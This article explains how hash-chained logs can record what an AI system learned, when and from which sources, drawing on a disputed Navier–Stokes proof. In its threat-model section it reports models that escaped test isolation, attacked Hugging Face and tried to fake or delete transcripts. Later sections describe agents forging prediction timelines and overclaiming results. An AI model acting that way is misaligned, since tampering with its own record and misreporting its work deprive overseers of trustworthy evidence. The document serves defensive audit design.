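# Hash-chained records of what an AI system learned, when it learned it and from which sources

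## What the record is for and what it must withstand

A hash-chained knowledge record is a log of what an AI system has taken in or produced and can later use. Each entry describes one knowledge item, such as a web page the system fetched, something a user told it, the output of a tool or a summary the system wrote itself. The entry holds the item's content or a fingerprint of it, the time it arrived and the earlier items it came from. Cryptography ties each entry to the one before, so nobody can change an earlier entry without detection. Engineers have long used the same techniques to date documents and to log the certificates that identify websites. Applying them to the knowledge of AI systems is newer, and is most clearly needed when two parties disagree about who learned what from whom.

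### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, because they allow a fluid under a smooth outside force to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of these problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 agents, copies of the model that work on a task and message one another, had the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

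Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on closely related equations and had not yet published. Buckmaster dates their main result, a breakdown of the Euler equations (the same fluid without viscosity) under a smooth force, to 15 August. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he grew suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was using the forced approach, and OpenAI arrived at a forced proof within days of hearing the rumours. He had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI staff whether the model had access to those sessions, and they told him it did not look up user data. He says he got no answer when he asked about training. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and he has called for an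 independent investigation.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released. It also says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, that it gave separate groups of agents every variant of the official problem, including the forced ones, and that the proofs differ significantly. Its agents proved a breakdown for the Euler equations with no outside force. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, confirmed that rumours about Anthropic had prompted the attempt and wrote that "the approaches appear to be different". Buckmaster disputes that last claim. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who negotiated with him, says the team lacked the expertise in fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies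 trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

The two sides also disagree about authorship, which a record of what an AI system knew would not help resolve. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's removal and threatened Buckmaster's career. Bubeck denies that he tried to take Alpöge off the pair's own work, and has apologised for the career remark, calling it a poor choice of words.

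OpenAI's position on whether it had trained on the pair's data hardened within a day. In its announcement, the company said this was unlikely but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. On 9 September it told the *New York Times* "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months could not have influenced the system, including through training, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. That period includes the result of 15 August, so the denial covers the drafts that matter most. It does not cover the earlier part of the project, which by Buckmaster's account had run for most of a year. OpenAI also offered no evidence for the denial that an outsider could check.

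TNW lists what would settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what is in the agents' logs. The plan matters because, as Mills notes, by default OpenAI does not train on what enterprise customers type, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

### What was known, by when, and from what

To judge this dispute, an outsider needs to know what OpenAI's people and agents knew, by what date they knew it, and from which sources. A knowledge record exists to make those questions answerable.

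The content matters because a competitor who hears that somebody has solved a problem learns only that it is solvable, while one who also hears that the solution used a smooth outside force learns where to look. OpenAI admits to having heard that problems had been solved, and an entry with the wording of the rumour would show what else, if anything, it heard.

The acquisition time, when the system first received an item, matters because nothing that reached OpenAI on 6 September can have shaped a proof its agents finished on 5 September. OpenAI says it learned of the pair's forced Euler result only in talks after its own project was complete. The result existed from 15 August, but that date does not show when OpenAI's agents or staff obtained it.

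Two proofs may be similar because they draw on the same earlier work, even if neither side copied the other. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. That work could explain any similarity between the proofs. According to OpenAI, its agents solved the unforced Euler problem, staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and staff then used Codex to gather the best insights of each group into new prompts. In a knowledge record, each of these steps would be an entry pointing back to the entries it drew on, so an investigator could trace the proof to its origin. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes alone, so software would have to do the tracing.

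If OpenAI produced such a record from its own servers, Buckmaster would have little reason to accept it. The party that runs the record, here called the keeper, usually also operates the AI system and has the most to gain from altering the record. Ordinary logs don't solve this problem, because a log without protection against later changes can be trusted only as far as whoever holds it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works relevant to tracing what AI agents do and why, and found no mention of signing or any other such protection in the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems it compared.

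### Digests and signatures

The remedy starts with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any string of bytes, a word or a whole library, into a short output of fixed length. That output is the digest. The procedure involves no secret: anyone who runs it on the same bytes gets the same digest. SHA-256, a very widely used hash function, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Here is its output for a five-letter word, without and with a capital:

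```
hello   2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello   185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

The two words differ by a single bit in the usual encoding of text. Their digests match in three of 64 positions, and two unrelated digests would match in about four by chance.

Someone who has noted a document's digest can recompute it years later, and if the two digests match, the document is byte for byte the same. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a proposal for an event recorder for AI agents, cautions that a match does not show who wrote the document, whether they had authority to write it, or whether any of it is true.

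The digest also does not give the document away. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published the digest of their Euler proof on 15 August without disclosing a line of it, and shown the proof later. (With short or predictable text this fails, because anyone can hash guesses until one matches.)

The hash chain depends on nobody finding two different inputs with the same digest. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are more possible inputs than digests. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision with a feasible amount of computing. For a digest of *n* bits, blind search takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, because each new input might match any of the earlier ones. For SHA-256, that is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Finding an input that matches one particular digest takes about 2^*n* attempts.

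The lower figure matters more when the keeper is a suspect, because the keeper can choose both inputs. A keeper able to make collisions could prepare a harmless document and a damning one with the same digest, enter one in the record, and later produce whichever was more useful. Researchers published collisions for the older functions MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017, so a new record should use neither. Brömme picks SHA-512 as a cautious choice for records that must last, but notes that the American standards body NIST still approves SHA-256.

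A digest does not show whose document it is, so the signer adds a digital signature. The signer has a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public, and computes the signature from the private key and the document's digest. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits this exact document and was made by someone holding the private key. That person is usually the key's owner, but could be a thief who copied it.

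A keeper's own signatures give little protection if the keeper is dishonest, because the keeper can sign a different set of entries tomorrow with last month's dates, and every signature will be valid. A signature helps only if the keeper cannot make it, such as one from a timestamp authority, an outside service that signs a digest together with the time it received the digest.

Neither tool stops anyone from altering a file. No record on a disk the keeper owns can be tamper-proof, meaning that nobody can change it. It can be tamper-evident, meaning that a check will reveal a change. Just as the seal on a medicine bottle protects only a customer who looks at it, the check works only if somebody holds an earlier digest and makes the comparison. A failed check does not restore the original. If the keeper has destroyed the only copy of a page, a reader can use its digest to detect any substitute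 but can learn almost nothing from it about what the page contained.

### Who might cheat, and how

The first threat to the record is its keeper, who controls the storage, the signing keys and the clock. A company accused of borrowing an idea may want to delete the entry for it or give it a later date. The same company may want an earlier date if it is claiming priority.

The AI system itself may interfere with the record. Brömme recounts an incident from 2026 in which OpenAI models under test got around their isolation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that roughly 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. The investigators also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and limited successful demonstrations of faking the record of a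 tool call. The recorder, the software that writes the entries, should therefore be outside the AI system's reach.

An intruder mostly wants to erase the signs of a break-in. At worst, an intruder gains all the keeper's powers, so a design that withstands the keeper will largely withstand intruders too.

The supplier of a source can cheat without touching the record. A website's owner can put a false date on a page, change the page after the system has read it, or serve the system a version that no other visitor sees. The record helps its keeper here because it preserves what the system received, but it does not protect against a page that was false to begin with.

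Between them these parties have nine attacks to choose from:

- Edit: changing the content, time or stated sources of an existing entry.
- Insertion: slipping a new entry in among old ones.
- Deletion: taking an entry out of the middle.
- Reordering: moving entries so that one item seems to have arrived before another.
- Cutting off the end: dropping the latest entries and presenting the rest as complete.
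- Backdating: making an entry appear older than it is.
- Rewriting everything: throwing the record away and computing a new, consistent one from the first entry on.
- Forking: showing one history to one party and a different history to another.
- Never recording: keeping an item out of the record from the start.

In a hash chain, each entry's digest also covers the previous entry's digest. Editing, inserting, deleting or reordering entries therefore breaks the links unless someone recomputes every digest from that point on, which the record's keeper can do. Detecting a rewrite, a fork or a missing end requires a witness, an outside party that has kept earlier copies of the record's latest digest. Detecting a backdated entry requires a clock the keeper does not control.

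Checking the hashes cannot reveal an item that nobody recorded. Brömme describes a worse case, in which a compromised logging system suppresses the real exchange and records a harmless one in its place, and every digest still matches. A source can also go unrecorded without any hacking. If a researcher hears of a method over dinner and types it into a prompt as a hunch, even a flawless record will show a prompt with no source.

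### Stored knowledge and knowledge in weights

An entry needs a distinct item to describe. Much of what an AI system uses comes in this form, such as fetched documents, saved notes and a database of things users have said. These are stored outside the model. Each arrives at a definite moment, and the recorder can hash and enter it immediately.

The rest is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training adjusts them a little at a time over an enormous quantity of text, so what the model learns from one document is spread over many weights and mixed with what it learns from others. There is no separate piece to hash, which makes this knowledge much harder to date. The keeper can hash the whole file of weights, but that only identifies which version of the model was running, not what it had learned.

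Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its agents had access to his Codex sessions, which is a question about stored knowledge. A complete record of the prompts, pages and messages the agents received would let an outsider test OpenAI's denial. He also asked whether the model had trained on the sessions, which is a question about weights. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and moved its agents to a further trained version while they were still working on the problem. Even a complete record of what the agents read would not show what that version had learned in training.

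## Recording each item as the system learns it

OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on its user's computer, keeps its memory mainly in plain text files. Some hold what the user asked it to remember on a particular day, and others hold longer-lasting facts and details about the user. Anyone with access to the computer can edit these files. To find out what an investigator could recover from such a machine, Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw on a virtual computer and compared copies of its disk from before and after each action.

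The session transcripts preserve the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, and whatever part of the model's reasoning its provider released. An investigator can estimate what a memory file contained on a given day by replaying the assistant's reads and edits of it, but this misses any change that a person made in an editor. OpenClaw also deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours and does not store the context window, which is all the text the model receives when it responds. An investigator can therefore only approximate what information the model had when it acted.

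Recording each item as it arrives would spare the investigator most of this work, provided whoever keeps the record has chosen the right events to log.

### What counts as learning something

The system can save a page to disk long before the model reads it, and the model may never read it. The keeper has to decide whether to record when the page is saved, when the model reads it, or both. Each choice makes the record larger or leaves a gap in it.

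| Event | Cost of recording it | Gap if the recorder skips it |
|---|---|---|
| The system fetches a page or document | Few entries, but large content | Nobody can show when outside material came in |
| A user or another agent sends a message | Millions of entries in a large team of agents | Hints and rumours come in without a trace |
| A tool returns a result | Many entries, most of them trivial | Search results and database answers have no date |
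| The system retrieves a stored item into the context window | The most entries, since one item can come back thousands of times | An auditor can show that the system held the item, but not that the model saw it |
| The system saves a summary or note | Few entries, with little content | Later answers lead back to a note of unknown origin |

The entries are small. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format for AI agents, estimates 500 to 2,000 bytes per entry, not counting the content the entry describes. At that size, entries for the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged about Navier–Stokes would take up 1.4 to 5.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The content takes more room, but the keeper needs to store each distinct item only once, however many entries refer to it.

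A record meant to settle disputes should have a short entry for every retrieval, with the digests of the retrieved items but not their content. A system may hold a million documents and show the model five, and the entry made when an item first arrived doesn't show whether the model later saw it. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that records retrieval only in part. It keeps the latest list of retrieved items and attaches that list to the next item the agent saves. If the agent reads an item and acts on it without saving anything, no entry shows the retrieval, and a second retrieval replaces the first list.

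### The fields of an entry

Ouyang and Hou built MemLineage for security. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, wait for an agent to summarise the page into its memory, and have the agent act on the summary weeks later. Stopping this requires knowing where every memory came from, so MemLineage's entries contain most of what a knowledge record needs. The table shows MemLineage's fields for an invented case in which a company's purchasing assistant fetches a news page about a supplier on 12 March and saves a one-sentence summary.

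| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for the entry | A number that belongs to this summary alone |
| Content | The item itself, encrypted if the keeper wishes | "Norbury Castings stopped trading on 5 March." |
| Writer | The user, agent, tool or outside source that wrote the item | The purchasing assistant |
| Source digest | The SHA-256 digest of the original data behind the item | The digest of the news page |
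| Context digest | The SHA-256 digest of the model's context at the time of writing | The digest of the assistant's instructions, the page and the conversation so far |
| Time | The moment of writing, in nanoseconds | 12 March, shortly after 9 a.m. |
| Trust level | One of four grades, from trusted to external | Untrusted, because the summary comes from a web page |
| Parents | The identifiers of the entries that the item may derive from | The entry for the news page |
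| Weights | An estimate, from 0 to 1, of each parent's influence | 0.9 for the news page |
| Nonce | 16 random bytes | Different in every entry |
| Signature | The writer's digital signature over all the other fields | Made with the assistant's key |

The source digest links the assistant's one-sentence summary to the page it came from. Anyone who later has a copy of that page can use the digest to prove that it is the one the assistant fetched, then judge whether the summary was fair.

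The context digest would have helped with OpenClaw. An investigator who believes they know what the context window contained can assemble it, hash it and compare the digests. But if a single character is wrong, the digests will not match, and the mismatch will not show where the mistake is. The entry should therefore also list everything in the context window, in order, including the system's standing instructions. An investigator can then rebuild the context from that list and the stored items, and check the result against the digest.

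MemLineage identifies each parent entry by number, which is enough if the keeper is honest, but a dishonest keeper could put a different entry under the same number. A causal reference is safer because it is the digest of the parent entry, and a different entry would have a different digest. The nonce makes every entry unique, so nobody can pass off a copy of an old entry as a new one.

Ouyang and Hou assume that the attacker can neither tamper with the computer running MemLineage nor read its signing keys. But whoever keeps a disputed record can do both, so the signature gives an outsider little reason to trust the record.

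Sharif's Agent Audit Trail format has twelve required fields and records what an agent did rather than what it knew. It shares the terms "parent" and "trust level" with MemLineage but uses them differently. An entry's parent is the previous entry in the session, so software that treated parents as sources would record every entry as derived from the one before it. The trust level, from L0 to L4, describes how well the agent has proved its identity, not how trustworthy the content is.

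Some of Sharif's fields are worth borrowing. They identify the session, the version of the agent software and, optionally, the model, which an auditor needs to tell which of several systems learned an item. Another field shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. In a knowledge record, the recorder should write the entry before it passes the item to the model. Otherwise a crash can leave the model with an item that has no entry. Sharif also allows only digests in the log, so anyone who wants to keep the raw content has to store it separately. That protects privacy, but an auditor will learn little from the log if the separate store is lost.

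Agent Audit Trail is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Drafts lapse after six months at most, and the second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF listed the first version, which Sharif submitted in March, as an individual's draft, and the second still has the type of file name used for individual drafts. A common format may take a while. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a request to form an IETF working group, lists a data model for such records among the things still to be created. Anyone building a record now will have to choose a format and document it.

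### Three dates for one fact

MemLineage's single time field is not enough. In the example, suppose the supplier really stopped trading on 3 March. The assistant ordered parts from it on 10 March, fetched the news page on 12 March and paid a deposit on 15 March. The page gave the wrong date, 5 March, and on 20 March an employee corrected it. The company now wants to know whether the assistant was aware of the closure when it ordered and when it paid. The answer depends on which date the record kept:

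| Only date in the record | Did it know on 10 March, when it ordered? | Did it know on 15 March, when it paid? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, when the supplier stopped trading | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| 12 March, when the page arrived | No | Yes |
| 20 March, when someone last changed the item | No | No (wrong) |

If the company went by the first date, it would blame the assistant for an order the assistant had no reason to refuse. Going by the last date, the one given by a text file's modification date, would lead it to excuse a payment the assistant should never have made. The company can judge both the order and the payment correctly only by using the acquisition time.

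The other dates still matter, because an auditor may need to know exactly what the assistant believed. On 15 March its memory implied that the supplier had still been trading on 4 March, but after the correction it implied the opposite. For such cases, Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, uses a distinction from database design between valid time, when a fact is true in the world, and record time, when the system learned it. To reconstruct a past belief, Banu's software takes the versions on record when the decision was made and selects those that apply to the date in question.

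This works only if a correction leaves the old version in place. Banu's software adds the corrected fact as a new record that points to the one it replaces. It also writes an end date into the old record, which would break a hash chain, because changing an entry changes its digest. The end date is unnecessary, since the old version stopped being current when the new entry arrived. A hash chain also does not need a separate "last changed" field, because that date is the acquisition time of the latest correction.

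*ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) reports that the memory system Zep stores four dates for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system created it and when the system retired it. A builder who starts from MemLineage's entry should add the period in which the fact held, as far as the source gives it, and a reference to any entry that the new one replaces. If the recorder sometimes falls behind, the entry also needs separate fields for when the system learned the item and when the recorder wrote it down. Sharif lets busy systems process entries in batches but requires the timestamp to show when the event happened. These fields alone do not prevent backdating.

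### From an entry to a digest

A hash function takes bytes, and software can turn the same entry into bytes in many ways. These two lines are the same record in JSON, a common text format for data:

```
{"writer":"user","trust":0}
{"trust": 0, "writer": "user"}
```

The first line has 27 bytes and the second has 30, so their digests are unrelated. If a database reordered the fields when saving a record, the record would fail its check even though nobody had altered its content. A keeper who had altered a record could also blame the failed check on formatting.

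A canonical encoding solves this by allowing only one way to write each record. Sharif requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts fields by name and removes unnecessary spaces, so both lines become `{"trust":0,"writer":"user"}`. Ouyang and Hou use a canonical form of CBOR, a binary format. The JSON scheme stores numbers with about 16 significant digits, but the current time in nanoseconds since 1970 has 19. A time stored as a number could therefore be off by up to 128 nanoseconds, and two different times could become identical. Entries in JSON should store such times as text.

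Two different records must also never produce the same bytes. If the recorder simply joined the fields, the writer "tool:a" with the content "bc" would give the same bytes as the writer "tool:ab" with the content "c", and a signature for one record would also be valid for the other. Ouyang and Hou require canonical encoding because of this risk.

These rules apply to the entry, not the item it describes. The recorder should hash a web page exactly as it arrived, because tidying it first would destroy evidence of what the server sent.

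Short content needs another precaution, because someone can recover it from its digest by hashing guesses until one matches. Sharif's claim that a digest "cannot be reversed to recover the original data" is true of a long document but not of text short enough to guess. In the draft's own example, the digest of the input begins 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the digest of the word "test", and the digest of the agent's reasoning matches that of the single character "1". These are placeholders, but a real entry might describe a yes or no, a date of birth or a six-digit code, and a laptop can hash all million six-digit codes in about a second.

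The solution is a salt, a random string that the recorder adds to the content before hashing. With a 128-bit salt, someone who guesses the content correctly still has 2^128 possible salts to try to confirm the guess. The keeper stores the salt with the content, apart from the entry, and reveals both to prove what the entry describes. MemLineage's nonce does not serve as such a salt, because every reader can see it in the entry and the source digest does not cover it.

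Salting also lets the keeper delete personal data. Once the keeper has destroyed the content and the salt, nobody can use the remaining digest to check guesses about the content, and the entry can stay in the chain. The drawback is that two systems that fetched the same page will have different digests for it, so nobody can discover the common source by comparing their entries until both keepers reveal their salts.

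### Who writes the entries

The simplest recorder is the AI system itself, which could take notes as it reads, but those notes would be weak evidence. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier test of nine leading models on scientific requests. The most common fault, found in 31.4% of assessments, was claiming more than the work supported.

K-Dense BYOK, an AI research assistant, keeps two records. The agent writes a lab notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application that runs the agent writes a separate log, with one line for each action the agent takes. Each line gives the time, the tool and its inputs, the model, and the files the action read or changed, with their SHA-256 digests. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. If the notebook cites a figure and the agent later redraws it, the application can flag the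 citation as out of date.

The application also labels each link between an action and a file according to the evidence for it. A link is "observed" if the tool named the file, or if the file changed during a command and no neighbouring action could account for the change. It is "inferred" if another action might have caused the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own statement. The application never upgrades a declared link. Other recorders could usefully label links this way, so that an auditor can separate what the recorder detected from what the AI system reported.

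K-Dense BYOK's application monitors commands from outside, so it can detect what a command did to the files in the working folder but not what happened inside the command. It detects changes by file size and modification time, so it misses a rewrite that leaves both the same. When the agent hands work to a helper, the application reconstructs that work afterwards, and a digest computed then cannot show what a file contained earlier.

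When a record is disputed, the protection of the log itself is a bigger concern. Brueckner and colleagues call the notebook hash-chained in their title, but the log they describe contains digests of files and none that link one line to the next. The log is also a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with all the researcher's own permissions, so it could probably edit the log even though it has no tool for doing so. The recorder should run on a separate machine, or at least under an account whose files the AI system cannot change.

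*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring how AI agents handle evidence in research, describes a form of cheating called timeline forgery. An agent gets an unexpected result and then claims to have predicted it. This is easy if the agent controls its own record, because it could edit its earlier notes to add the prediction. Shi and colleagues accept a prediction only if their software finds the exact words in the step where they first appeared. This rules out the forgery as long as the record comes from the harness, the software that runs the model and logs each step.

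Their results give good reason not to rely on an agent's own claims. In two sets of runs where the logs showed each experiment's actual result, only 16% of the agents' claimed improvements were genuine in one set and 29% in the other. The test for forgery can expose a prediction that first appears after the result, but a missing prediction does not prove that the agent never made one, because some models' reasoning is never logged.

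Sharif lets agents write their own entries only at the two lowest trust levels. At higher levels, the draft recommends that an independent component with its own signing key write them, such as a gateway that carries all the agent's traffic. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another Internet-Draft, gives the signing key to the log's operator so that an agent cannot forge its own trail. A gateway suits a knowledge record because it can record each page or message before the model reads it. Items already in the system's memory do not pass through the gateway, so the memory store needs a recorder too.

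Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter entries, but a keeper who runs the recorder may well have one.

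## Linking entries so that changes show

Giving each entry its own digest protects the entries but doesn't show whether any are missing. Someone can delete an entry together with its digest, and every remaining entry will still pass its check. A hash chain computes each digest from both the entry and the previous digest, so removing an entry makes the next one fail its check.

### The chain formula

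The recorder starts from a fixed value h₀ and computes the digest of entry number i like this:

```
hᵢ = H(tag ‖ i ‖ hᵢ₋₁ ‖ enc(eᵢ))
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, eᵢ is the entry, enc is its canonical encoding, and ‖ joins byte strings end to end. The latest digest is called the head.

The previous digest, hᵢ₋₁, depends on the previous entry and on the digest before that, and so on back to the start, so the head depends on every entry in the record.

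The fixed h₀ stops the keeper from dropping the beginning. A keeper free to choose the starting value could delete the first hundred entries and present h₁₀₀ as the start. h₀ can be any public value. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes a design for logs on a computer that an attacker might take over. Schneier and Kelsey start from twenty bytes of zeros and note that there is no security reason for that choice.

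The number i stops anyone from renumbering entries to hide a gap. It also completes the proof below that two different records cannot share a head.

The tag is a short constant that names the purpose of the digest and the version of the format. The same software also hashes web pages and keys, and the tag prevents a digest made for one purpose from being accepted for another. The checker uses the version to determine which fields to hash. According to the documentation of *waxseal*, a logging library, one production system added fields without marking the version, and every old entry then failed its check.

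The canonical encoding prevents formatting differences from changing the digest. The tag, the number and the previous digest each have a fixed length, so the joined fields can be split in only one way.

Each digest depends on the previous one, so a single writer has to add entries one at a time, even when many agents are working at once. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a log for AI agents that run for hours or days, lets the recorder mark entries from actions that ran at the same time. Without that mark, an auditor might conclude that one of two simultaneous items came first and influenced the other, when the chain shows only the order in which the recorder wrote them.

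### Why two different records cannot share a head

If someone produces two different records with the same head, the last step of each gave the same digest. If the bytes that went into those two steps were different, the two inputs are a collision.

If the same bytes were hashed at the last step, the two records have the same last number, the same last entry and the same digest before it. The records are therefore equally long, and we can compare the previous step, where the digests also match. Because the records differ somewhere, repeating this comparison eventually reaches a step where different bytes gave the same digest. That is a collision in H, which nobody can feasibly find for SHA-256.

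Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives a proof of this kind for a chain without entry numbers. The proof works for records of equal length but has a gap when the lengths differ. If a record of three entries and one of five share a head, all three entries of the shorter record might match the last three of the longer one. Walking back from the head then reaches h₀ in the shorter record with two entries left in the longer one, so the longer record's second digest happens to equal h₀. This is not a collision, because only one input is involved. Kao makes a similar mistake in the proof by counting a single input that contains its own digest as a collision.

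Even without the number in the formula, the chain is safe in practice, because finding an input that hashes to a chosen value is even harder than finding a collision. Including the number gives the last steps of the two records different inputs, 3 and 5, so the proof needs no second assumption.

Anyone who holds a head, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, can therefore recognise the one record that matches it, whether that record has five entries or five million. Nobody, including the record's keeper, can feasibly produce a different record with the same head.

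### Tampering with a five-entry record

The purchasing assistant from the earlier example read that Norbury Castings had stopped trading and paid it a deposit anyway. Its record might look like this, with invented digests shortened to four characters:

| No. | Time | Item | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March, 14:02 | Norbury's price list | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 10 March, 10:15 | Confirmation of the order | a41c | 7e09 |
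| 3 | 12 March, 09:03 | News page: Norbury has stopped trading | 7e09 | c3d8 |
| 4 | 12 March, 09:04 | The assistant's summary of the page | c3d8 | 15bf |
| 5 | 15 March, 11:30 | Confirmation of the deposit | 15bf | 92e6 |

A checker goes through the record from the top and tests three things at each entry. The entry's number must be one higher than the last, its stored previous digest must match the digest of the entry above, and its own stored digest must match the one the checker recomputes with the formula. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or blocks an AI agent's actions and logs each decision in a hash chain. The gateway's check finds the first break and distinguishes the same three errors.

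The company would like to hide that its assistant knew about the closure before it paid. Here is what happens if somebody makes one change to the record and leaves everything else alone:

| Change | Check first fails at | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Edit: entry 3 now describes a page about Norbury's new catalogue | Entry 3 | The recomputed digest is 48b0, but the stored one is c3d8 |
| Changed timestamp: entry 3 moves from 12 March to 16 March | Entry 3 | The recomputed digest is no longer c3d8 |
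| Insertion: a forged email from Norbury, numbered 3 and correctly linked to entry 2, goes in before the news page | The genuine entry 3 | The number 3 appears twice, and the stored previous digest is 7e09 instead of the forged entry's 5d21 |
| Deletion: entry 3 disappears | Entry 4 | The number jumps from 2 to 4, and the stored previous digest is c3d8 instead of 7e09 |
| Swap: entries 3 and 5 change places | The deposit, now in third place | The number jumps from 2 to 5, and the stored previous digest is 15bf instead of 7e09 |

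The forged email passes all three tests, and the failure appears only at the genuine entry that now follows it. After a deletion, the failure also appears at the next entry, even though that entry is unaltered. An auditor should therefore examine both the entry that failed and the place just before it.

If a forger deletes entry 3 and renumbers entry 4 as 3, the gap in the numbering disappears, but the renumbered entry no longer matches its digest because the recorder included the original number in the hash.

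The timestamp check can detect only changes made after the recorder wrote the time, not whether the time was right to begin with. If the recorder's clock was wrong, the chain will still pass the check even though its dates are wrong.

A checker with a trusted copy of the head could detect a change without the stored digests, by recomputing the chain from h₀ and comparing only the final result, but a mismatch would not show where the record had changed.

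If the entries contain only digests of the items, the checker must also hash the stored items and compare the results with those digests. Otherwise the company could replace the saved news page without changing entry 3, and the chain would still pass every test.

### What a chain costs

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured how long it takes to add an entry to a chain like this. AuditWeave is a small Python library that records the documents, searches, model outputs and human approvals behind a conclusion, so that a reviewer can trace the conclusion back to its evidence. On one core of an ordinary server processor, recording an entry took 22.42 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 0.24 for adding the same data to a plain list in memory. That is 93 times slower, but still about 44,600 entries a second. In Kodathala's experiments, a call to a language model took between 1.1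 and 12.5 seconds, so nobody would notice the delay from recording an entry.

A second test varied the length of the record:

| Entries | Recording, per entry | Checking, per entry | Checking the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.8 microseconds | 12.7 microseconds | 1.3 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 24.7 microseconds | 11.9 microseconds | 11.9 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 26.5 microseconds | 12.2 microseconds | 122 milliseconds |
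| 100,000 | 38.9 microseconds | 12.1 microseconds | 1.21 seconds |

Checking time grows in proportion to the number of entries, because the checker recomputes every digest. Recording an entry took almost 50% longer at 100,000 entries than at 10,000, though Nakrani describes the recording time as effectively constant. At these speeds, checking the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents sent about Navier–Stokes would take about 33 seconds, not counting the time to hash any long documents they refer to. An auditor who has checked a record up to some head can save that head and start from there next time.

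Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per entry for their own chain, also written in Python, on a laptop-class Apple processor. Both figures come from the papers' own benchmarks, but both indicate that a chain takes tens of microseconds per entry.

Nakrani also tested whether AuditWeave detects tampering. In each of 2,000 trials, the test program built a fresh record, made one random change and ran the check. The changes were edits, swaps, deletions and insertions, 500 of each, and the check detected them all. As Nakrani points out, this follows from the way a hash chain works, so the test only confirms that the code has no obvious mistakes. The test also didn't include forgers who try to repair the digests after making a change.

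### What the chain cannot show

In two other tests, the plain chain missed some changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. The plain chain caught every swap, but it caught edits and deletions at only nine of the ten positions. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, deleted one random entry from a log in each of 2,000 trials, and the plain chain caught 88.2% of the deletions.

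Every miss involved the last entry. No later entry contains its digest, so removing it causes no mismatch. In the example, the company can delete entries 4 and 5, and the first three will pass every test. The check that Nakrani describes would miss this too, so presumably none of AuditWeave's 500 deletions removed the last entry.

The percentages depend on the test setup. A random deletion has a 1-in-n chance of hitting the last of n entries, so Tallam's result suggests logs of roughly eight or nine entries. In a log of 10,000, a random deletion would almost always be noticed. But forgers do not delete at random, and an intruder most wants to remove the newest entries, which show the break-in.

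Bindschaedler and colleagues' plain chain also did not detect an edit to the last entry, because each entry stored only the previous entry's digest. Storing each entry's own digest as well exposes a careless edit to the last entry, but a forger can recompute that digest.

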